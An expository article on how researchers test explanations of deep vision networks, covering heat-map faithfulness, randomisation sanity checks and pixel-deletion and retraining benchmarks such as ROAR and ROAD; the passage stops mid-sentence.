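# Experimental methods for testing explanations of deep vision models

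## What counts as an explanation of a vision network, and what would prove it wrong?

A vision network is a deep neural network that takes an image as input. It usually returns a score for each class on a fixed list ("husky", "wolf", "school bus"), and the class with the highest score is its answer. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, determines how the network turns pixels into scores, by adjusting millions of numerical parameters until the scores are right on a large set of labelled photographs. Nobody can tell what the network relies on by reading those parameters.

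Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining these networks. Some methods mark the parts of a photograph that mattered for a decision, some describe what an internal component responds to, and some produce general statements about the cues a network uses. Many of the resulting explanations look persuasive, but experiments are needed to test whether they are correct. These experiments borrow heavily from statistics, neuroscience and the psychology of perception.

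### How an image becomes a set of scores

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the stack as a single formula, which for two layers is f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. In this formula, x is the image, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and φ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Deep networks repeat this pattern many times.

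A convolutional network restricts each layer's weights to a set of small filters, often three pixels by three. The layer slides every filter across the image and computes how well it matches the patch at each position. Each filter produces a grid of match scores, which researchers call a channel. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids. Some layers also shrink the grids, so later filters cover larger parts of the image and can respond to more complex patterns than edges and patches of colour. A final layer turns the last set of channels into class scores.

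A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant each patch is to every other patch, then adds to each list a mixture of the others, weighted by relevance. This lets distant parts of the image interact from the first layer, which the small filters of a convolutional network do not allow. After a dozen or more layers, the network computes the class scores from a summary of all the lists.

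In both families, a unit is one neuron or channel, and its activation is the number it computes for a given image. A feature is a pattern that the network represents, such as fur or a curved edge. The network can represent a feature with a single unit or with a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units.

Directions matter because single units are often hard to describe, since one unit may respond to several unrelated patterns. According to a popular hypothesis called superposition, networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the standard tool for separating such features, the sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list, almost all zeros, from which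 it must reconstruct the original. Each entry in the longer list is only a candidate feature. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same activations allow more than one such decomposition. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, mostly from work on language models, that the features depend on the data used to train the autoencoder.

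### Three kinds of explanation

A heat map explains one decision about one image by giving every pixel or region an importance score. The simplest version scores each pixel by its gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM takes the channels of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them up into a coarse map of the regions that raise the class score. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average class score when that pixel was visible.

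These methods can produce different maps for the same decision because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a map of d pixels has d unknown scores and only one output to constrain them. Infinitely many maps fit that output, and each method produces a single one by using its own definition of importance.

A heat map also shows a location without showing what the network responds to there. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives an example with two classifiers, one for "pointy nose" and one for "big nose". Three heat-map methods marked the nose for both and produced nearly identical maps, although the classifiers' outputs are inversely related. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel suggests that this missing information may be one reason heat maps helped real users so little in complex cases.

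An account of a feature describes what one unit or direction responds to across all images. The simplest way to produce one is to collect the images that activate the unit most. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), for example, took the 65 training images of a class with the highest activation for a given unit and asked crowd workers whether heat maps for that unit marked the same thing across images. Other researchers produce a verbal label, such as "dog ears", or a feature visualisation, which is a synthetic image optimised to maximise the activation.

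Extreme examples can mislead researchers about a unit's ordinary behaviour. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell a thought experiment by the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár about a unit that responds to random noise. The most probable noise image is the average one, a plain grey square, so a method that searches for the optimal input may return grey. But the noise images that activate the unit in practice look like television static, so a viewer shown only the grey square would describe the unit wrongly.

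General claims state which cues a network, or a whole family of networks, uses across many images. The best-known example is the claim that convolutional networks recognise objects more by texture than by shape. One odd photograph can refute a heat map, but it can't refute a general claim. Finding that the pattern disappears on a different set of images, or in another network from the same family, casts doubt on a general claim.

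### A convincing map can be wrong

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. When they applied their explanation method, LIME, to a photograph of a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, it correctly marked the snow as the basis for the prediction.

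Suppose another method had returned a clean outline of the dog. Many viewers would find that map more sensible, because a person would point to the dog. The map would still be wrong, and anyone who believed it would wrongly expect the classifier to recognize a wolf on grass.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The paper is about language models, but its definitions also apply to images. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful heat map should mark all regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

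Real maps can fail in much the same way as the hypothetical outlined dog. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images in which a pasted tag indicated one class, and compared them with networks that did not rely on the tag. To check reliance, they added the tag to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the tag's class. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of answers switched, and as not reliant if fewer than 10% did. Then they measured how closely gradient maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. On a dog-breed task, the similarity was 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it (1 means identical), so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned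 almost nothing about whether the network used it.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes a deeper problem with visual inspection. When a map looks strange, the viewer cannot tell whether the network or the explanation method is at fault. The network and the method may both be faulty even when the map looks sensible, which is more dangerous because it builds trust in a bad network. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) similarly concludes that, for skin-cancer classifiers, a map highlighting the dark corners of the photograph is a good reason to discard a prediction, but a map highlighting the lesion does not yet show that the network has learned anything medically meaningful.

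In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated saliency maps from 1 to 5 on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they inspired trust. Such ratings are a reasonable measure of plausibility, but they cannot measure faithfulness, however many people are asked, because the raters have no independent knowledge of what the network computed. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which networks and images.

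### Accurate, general and open to checking

An explanation should first be accurate, meaning faithful to the case it explains. An accurate heat map marks what influenced a particular decision, and an accurate label for a unit describes the images that activate it and not those that don't.

An explanation should also generalize beyond the cases used to build it. The wolf classifier shows why fitting those cases is not enough. In its 20 training photographs, "wolf" and "snow" always occurred together, so explanations based on the animal and on the background fit equally well. Only photographs with one but not the other could separate the two explanations. Similarly, a label derived from a unit's top 65 images needs testing on other images, and a claim about all convolutional networks that rests on three of them needs testing on others.

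Finally, other people must be able to check the explanation. They need the network, the images, the code and a stated criterion for success, and they should reach the same conclusion when they repeat the test. Lee and colleagues set similar standards, requiring that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

### The logic of a test

An explanation is testable only if it implies a prediction that could fail. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate this by improving one hypothesis in steps. They start with the statement that units selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how networks function, which no observation could contradict. A slightly better version predicts that such units exist. This could be false, but finding a few selective units proves little without knowing how many would occur by chance. The next version predicts that disabling selective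 units will lower the network's accuracy.

In the strongest and most specific version of the explanation, disabling units selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and disabling the more selective units should lower it more. A rival explanation is that the network relies on combinations of units. In that case, silencing a curve direction that runs across many units should do more damage than silencing single units. The experiment can therefore support either explanation.

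The later versions rely on intervention, in which the experimenter changes something and measures the effect. Hu and colleagues explain that observation alone is too weak because a network's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its output. For example, an experimenter may be able to recover an image's background from a layer's activations even if the background has no effect on the class scores. Changing the background, or the activations that represent it, directly tests whether the scores depend on it.

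Interventions have side effects, however. Deleting pixels removes information but also produces an image unlike any the network saw in training, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which change caused a drop in the score. Disabling an internal component can instead understate its role, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

Explanations of a network need to be tested against controls. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks should routinely use similar controls, for instance by running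 each explanation method on a copy of the network with random weights. If the method returns an equally attractive explanation for that copy, the attractiveness of the original explanation is not evidence that it is correct.

A null control shows what a worthless explanation would score. For a heat map, the control might be a random map or the output of an edge detector that doesn't use the network. In a forced-choice task, where a participant must pick one of a few options, guessing gives an average score of 50% with two options and 25% with four. A score of 60% is therefore modest with two options but impressive with four.

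*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) adds a positive control, which checks that the test detects an effect the experimenter knows exists. Without one, a negative result may only mean that the test was not sensitive enough. Even when a method passes both null and positive controls, other explanations may fit the results equally well, so a prediction that distinguishes between two named explanations is more informative than a high score against chance.

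### Tests with and without people

Dembinsky and colleagues follow a common division between tests that show explanations to human participants and tests that compute a score automatically, for example by hiding the pixels that a map marks and recording how far the class score falls. They found 362 relevant publications on automatic tests alone and sorted the measures into 41 groups, so researchers have plenty of freedom to choose a measure that makes their results look good.

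Automatic tests are easy to run and can measure faithfulness without relying on anyone's taste. But explanations exist to inform people, and only studies with human participants can show whether they do. In the wolf study, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, the same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group saw worthless explanations, so the design cannot show how much of the change came from the explanations being right. Adebayo and colleagues did include a condition in which participants saw only the network's predictions.

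An explanation can improve human performance without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model by highlighting random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how it reached its answers.

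An explanation can also contain information about a network in a form that doesn't help a person looking at it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replaced the human viewer with a classifier trained to tell from explanations whether a network depended on a planted cue. On a set of simple synthetic images, the classifier succeeded with very high certainty, against a chance level of 0.5, even from heat maps in which the authors could see no signal that a person could use.

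## Does a heat map depend on what the network has learned?

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on random labels.

Suppose a toy network sees only two pixels and computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient map is the pair (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map. A method that returned the same map for all weights would provide no information about w₁ and w₂.

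### How the tests work

The weight test starts with a trained network, an image, and the heat map that a method produces for that image. The experimenter replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computes the map again, then repeats this for each layer below in turn until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They ran it in 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, to see how much a map depends on each layer.

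For the label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can only do this by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The paper then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. The test used small networks and two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

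Both tests need a way to measure how similar two maps are, and the 2018 paper used three:

- Rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the orders agree. Identical orders score 1 and unrelated orders score about 0. Many maps contain negative values, for pixels that lower the class score, so the experimenters computed this measure both with the signs and without them.
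- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch on brightness, contrast and structure.
- The third measure divides each map into cells, records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell, and correlates these "histograms of gradients" (HOG) between the maps.

The experimenters compared pure noise with real gradient maps for 50 images to learn what a low similarity score looks like. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

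### Which methods passed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so these two methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps, though crisp and attractive, stayed the same however much of the network the experimenters randomised. This method computes a gradient in the usual way, from the output back to the pixels, but sets negative values to zero at each non-linear step. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with entirely random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

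Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients does something similar, but averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank baseline to the real one. With both methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the measures that ignore signs stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

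This pattern arises because the gradient is multiplied by the image. The image is the same before and after randomisation, so its structure appears in the map whatever the gradient is. In MNIST the background pixels are zero, so the map is also zero there and always has the shape of the digit. Only the signs, which come from the gradient, show that the network has changed.

The label test gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, as did SmoothGrad maps, which average gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly in this test, but they still gave positive importance to most of the digit even though the network had learned only random labels.

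### The edge detector

As a control, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. Some heat maps were strikingly similar to the edge detector's output for the same photographs, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Because objects have outlines, an edge detector can highlight the part of a picture that seems relevant to the class, and a viewer who expects an explanation will easily mistake the edges for one.

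"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also explains why a heat map might contain edges without any learning. It considers a network with a single 3 × 3 filter that sets negative match scores to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the neighbouring positions where the match score is positive. In a uniform region, such as a clear sky, the pattern of positive and negative scores is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, which changes the gradient and makes the edge visible in the map, even if the filter weights are random. The paper conjectures that the same holds for networks with many layers.

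Edges in a heat map are therefore not evidence that the method is faithful, but they are not evidence against it either, because a network may rely on outlines.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) accepts that a method must depend on the network, but objects to the images used to test this. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should mark the digit. A network with random weights also responds to the digit, because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps may therefore agree even if the method is faithful to both networks. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often have a single centred object.

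They put this in the language of causal inference. The task determines which network the experimenter trains and also which images the experimenter tests it on, so it confounds the comparison. To remove the confounding, they average over the tasks t that an image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the heat map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The original test covers only the ordinary tasks in this sum.

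They then built tasks where a trained network and a random one should produce different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In a third, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed all three tests. On the joined photographs, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map marked both halves.

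This one clear case of dependence refutes the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the network. The evidence consists of example maps that the experimenters judged by eye. The paper they were answering warns about the dangers of that method, but a map that marks one photograph is easy to tell from a map that marks two.

The objection matters less to someone who wants to use the method on ordinary photographs. If the maps for a trained and an untrained network look the same on those photographs, the maps can't help that person find out whether training went wrong, no matter if the method or the task is responsible. The corrected criterion is also very easy to meet, because a difference on any one task usually makes the average non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that because the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass their version of the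 test, it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Does the procedure favour noisy maps?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the results of two tests. Guided Backpropagation does badly when the weights are random, and so does layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. But both methods clearly beat the gradient methods in a perturbation test that blurred the regions each map marked. Several members of the team had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check their arguments for themselves.

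One argument concerns SSIM. For a patch in map A and the same patch in map B, the index is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero, so the second factor is small and the similarity is low. In the weight test, low similarity counts as success. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may be part of the reason why gradient maps do so well. This objection is a matter of arithmetic and I see no answer to it as far as rankings are concerned.

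Rank correlation has the same weakness, since two unrelated noise maps also have unrelated pixel orders.

The other argument is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the part that is still trained and g is the random part above it. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on the grass, whatever g is, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after g is randomised. Binder and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They kept the layers up to the twelfth, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and found that lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant in LRP maps while hats, fingers and the outline of a fish stayed visible.

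Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a unit receives equally many strong and weak inputs, and every strong input is at least ten times as large as any weak one. When the strong inputs make a positive contribution, the weak ones have only about a 3% chance of matching it, according to the paper's formula. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, regardless of the layers above.

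Some networks barely change when one layer is randomised. ResNets contain skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When the experimenters randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed either, which was correct given how little the network's behaviour had changed.

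These points explain why maps stay similar in the early and middle steps of the test. They explain much less about the last step, where no trained layer remains. As the X-ray example shows, the Guided Backpropagation maps in the 2018 experiments were unchanged even at that step. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that random weights should alter an explanation. They recommend using the test only to establish whether random weights change a method's maps, not to rank the methods whose maps change.

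### The revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weight test. They kept the signs of the maps, and they randomised from the first layer upwards so that no trained lower layers could pass learned features to random layers above. They also proposed two new versions of the test, which deal with noise in different ways.

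Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) adds slight noise to the image 50 times and averages the 50 maps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. Averaging cancels much of the noise in a map, so a method can no longer score well just by being noisy. Gradient methods scored noticeably worse under this version, while the scores of Guided Backpropagation and one form of LRP hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for some of the original differences, but most of the gap remained.

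Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps altogether. It sorts the values in a map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy once every layer is random:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The reasoning is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered than a map of the trained network. This version compares only the trained network and the fully random one, so the order in which layers are randomized no longer matters. A method that always produces noise gets no credit, because its maps are equally disordered for both networks. Under this score, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 ranking.

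However, entropy ignores where the values are, so a map that shifted from the dog to the grass while keeping the same mix of values would score zero, although it had changed completely. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad also ranked slightly below random maps. Hedström and colleagues also measured each test's reliability under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. At least one of the new versions beat it in all 16 settings, often by a small margin, but none came close to 1.

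Perhaps their most useful finding is that the heat maps from every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree when the weights became random. All of these methods therefore pass if the test is scored only as pass or fail, as Binder and colleagues recommend.

### How researchers use the tests now

The original tests are still common. Wang and colleagues present them, with the same three similarity measures, as a standard part of evaluation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

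A recent case shows that the weight test can still find a real defect. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a trained network f as the difference g − h of two networks that have no negative weights, called a DC ("difference of convex functions") decomposition. They compute heat maps on the rewritten network with three new methods, SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. They then randomize the weights of the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 and compare the maps before and after. Lower numbers mean that the map changed more.

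| Method | HOG | Rank correlation (signed) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (4 versions) | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |
| SplitCAM (6 versions) | 0.724–0.804 | 0.096–0.729 | 0.148–0.319 |
| SplitGrad (6 versions) | 0.677–0.795 | 0.149–0.711 | 0.091–0.306 |
| Plain gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient × input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |

SplitLRP ranks the pixels in almost exactly the same order whether the final layers are trained or random. Only SSIM shows a change. The top-down objection applies here, since the lower layers were intact, and Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge the test's shortcomings. But a rank correlation of 0.999 is far higher than intact lower layers would lead us to expect. Their explanation is that without negative weights nothing cancels out, so the numbers grow enormously from layer to layer, and changes in the last layers become too small to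 matter. SplitCAM and SplitGrad correct for this growth, and their maps do change.

The paper also describes SplitCAM and SplitGrad as much more sensitive to the weights than all the existing methods it tested. Its results support this only for SSIM. On HOG, the plain gradient changed far more, and on rank correlation, gradient × input had a lower score than any of the new methods. In any case, the noise objection rules out this kind of ranking.

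### What a pass and a fail allow one to conclude

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new vision transformer passed the randomisation test. The maps had little in common before and after randomising the model's weights, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because fresh random noise would also have passed, as would a method that marked exactly the wrong regions, provided that it marked different wrong regions for different weights. A pass shows that a map is not merely a processed copy of the image, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the marked regions influenced the output.

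A fail is more informative than a pass, but only if three conditions hold. The randomisation must have changed the network's behaviour, which skip connections can prevent. The similarity measure must keep the informative part of the map, which the unsigned measures discarded for Integrated Gradients. And the image must contain something that a trained network would process differently from a random network. A single digit on a black background doesn't meet this last condition, so an unchanged map of it is weak evidence against a method.

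For the same reason, a faithful method must arguably be sensitive to the weights, though not in every individual map. Two different networks may use the same pixels in one photograph, but they will not do so in all photographs and on all tasks. When a method fails on varied images and the conditions above hold, its maps cannot help anyone debug the network. For the wolf classifier, such a method might mark the snow, but it would do the same for a network never trained on wolves.

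## Does removing the marked pixels change the network's answer?

A heat map can change when the network's weights change and still mark the wrong part of the photograph. A more direct test is to remove the marked pixels and see whether the network's answer changes. If the wolf classifier relies on snow, painting over the snow should lower its "wolf" score, while painting over the animal should hardly change it.

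### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko turned this idea into two scores in 2018, in the paper that introduced RISE. The experimenter first sorts the pixels by their value in the heat map. In the deletion test, the experimenter replaces the pixels in that order with a neutral fill, such as grey, and records the class score along the way. In the insertion test, the experimenter starts from an image made entirely of the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each test produces a curve, and the area under it is the result. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two areas as

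deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(x with the top k pixels replaced by x₀)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(x₀ with the top k pixels of x restored)

where f is the class score, x the photograph, x₀ the fill image and N the number of pixels. If the map is accurate, the score should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so a low deletion area and a high insertion area are good.

Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, so a map that rates the snow 0.9 and the wolf 0.8 gets the same scores as one that rates them 0.9 and 0.1.

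The two tests can also disagree because deletion measures whether the marked pixels are necessary, while insertion measures whether they are sufficient. In a photograph of two huskies, deleting one dog may leave the "husky" score high because the other is still there. Inserting the deleted dog into a blank image may be enough to produce the answer "husky".

### The fill can decide the winner

In this invented example, two maps mark pixels in the same husky photograph. Map A marks thousands of scattered pixels all over the fur, while map B marks a compact patch around the face. The table gives the "husky" score after the experimenter replaces or restores 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels. The average of the five scores approximates the area under the score curve.

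| Test and fill | Map | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, grey | A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Deletion, grey | B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Insertion, grey | A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, grey | B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Deletion, blur | A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
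| Deletion, blur | B | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Insertion, blur | A | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Insertion, blur | B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

When the marked pixels are replaced with grey, map A scores better on both tests, because thousands of grey dots on the fur create a harsh speckle that disrupts the network's early filters. When the pixels are blurred instead, map B scores better on both, although the maps and the network are the same. Each of map A's scattered pixels takes on roughly the colour of its neighbours, so the photograph barely changes at first, whereas blurring the face, which map B marks, destroys the eyes and muzzle.

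Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, but the model may paint another dog's face where the first one was. The score would then stay high even if the network relied entirely on the face.

The choice of fill can also change which method scores better in real comparisons. Schinagl and colleagues compared their own method, AHA, with an earlier one, MDA, using a vision transformer and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. MDA had the better insertion score with a black fill (0.577 against 0.569) and a slightly better one with a fill of average colour (0.601 against 0.599), but AHA scored better with blur (0.666 against 0.656). Averaged over the three fills, both scored 0.611. Changing the fill from black to blur raised AHA's score by almost 0.1, about ten times the largest gap between the two methods.

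### An image with holes is a strange image

The main objection to these tests is that replacing pixels, whatever the fill, produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. When a third of a photograph is painted grey, the deletion curve can't separate the effect of the lost information from the effect of the unfamiliar grey patches.

This matters most when the experimenter compares methods, because different maps leave differently shaped holes. In the invented example, map A beat the other map when the removed pixels were replaced with grey, largely because its holes disrupted the network more. Researchers have proposed two main fixes. One is to retrain the network on images with holes, so that holes are no longer outside its training data, and the other is to make the holes less noticeable.

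### ROAR: retrain on the damaged images

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed the first fix, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed a heat map for every training and test image, then replaced the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels it ranked highest with the average colour. They trained a new ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If the marked pixels carried information the network needed, the new network should do badly too. Because it had trained on images with such holes, their unfamiliarity could not explain the low accuracy.

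They did this on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, with five training runs per setting. As a control, they also removed pixels at random.

In the control, with 90% of the pixels removed at random, the retrained network still classified about 63.5% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with about 76.7% for a network trained and tested on intact images. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore contain enough information for most of the answers. A network trained only on intact photographs fails on most images this badly damaged, so much of its failure must come from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

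Removing the pixels marked by heat maps from plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients harmed the retrained network no more than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it did clearly better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. Plain gradients had passed the original randomisation test, so a map can depend heavily on the weights and still do no better than random on this one.

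ROAR is expensive. Five removal levels with five runs each come to 25 full training runs for every method on every dataset.

The more serious problem is that retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose an accurate map of the wolf classifier marks the snow. The experimenter removes the snow from every photograph and trains a new classifier, which learns to recognise the animals instead and does just as well. ROAR would give the map a bad score, although the map was right about the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when accuracy does not drop, the removed pixels may have been uninformative or the same information may have been available elsewhere in the image. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels contain information about the class that the rest of the image lacks, which depends on the dataset as much as on any particular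 network.

### ROAD: a fill that is harder to notice

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem with retraining, which is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a map marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of a bird, and a network trained on such images can learn to classify the holes. Accuracy then stays high, and the map scores poorly because it was precise. Random removal leaves no such shape, which may partly explain why it looked so competitive in ROAR.

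Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. When some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, because a perfectly smooth patch would be easy to detect.

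Rong and colleagues ranked heat-map methods on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, and Food-101, a set of food photographs. They used several versions of the test, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, with and without retraining. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the rankings often differed between versions. With the neighbour-based fill, the rankings were much more consistent. Retraining then made little difference to the ranking, so experimenters can skip it and test the original network, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

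ROAD keeps the network that needs explaining, but part of the original objection returns. The fill works well for small gaps. When the map marks one large region, averaging neighbouring pixels produces a smooth smear that doesn't occur in photographs or in the network's training images. Different versions of the test could also share an error, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

### When the score becomes the target

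Researchers usually treat deletion and insertion as exams for finished methods. Several methods published in 2026 optimise the exam score directly.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, start from an existing approach called greedy search. It divides the photograph into, say, 50 regions and builds the order one region at a time. At each step it tries every remaining region and keeps the one that gives the highest value of

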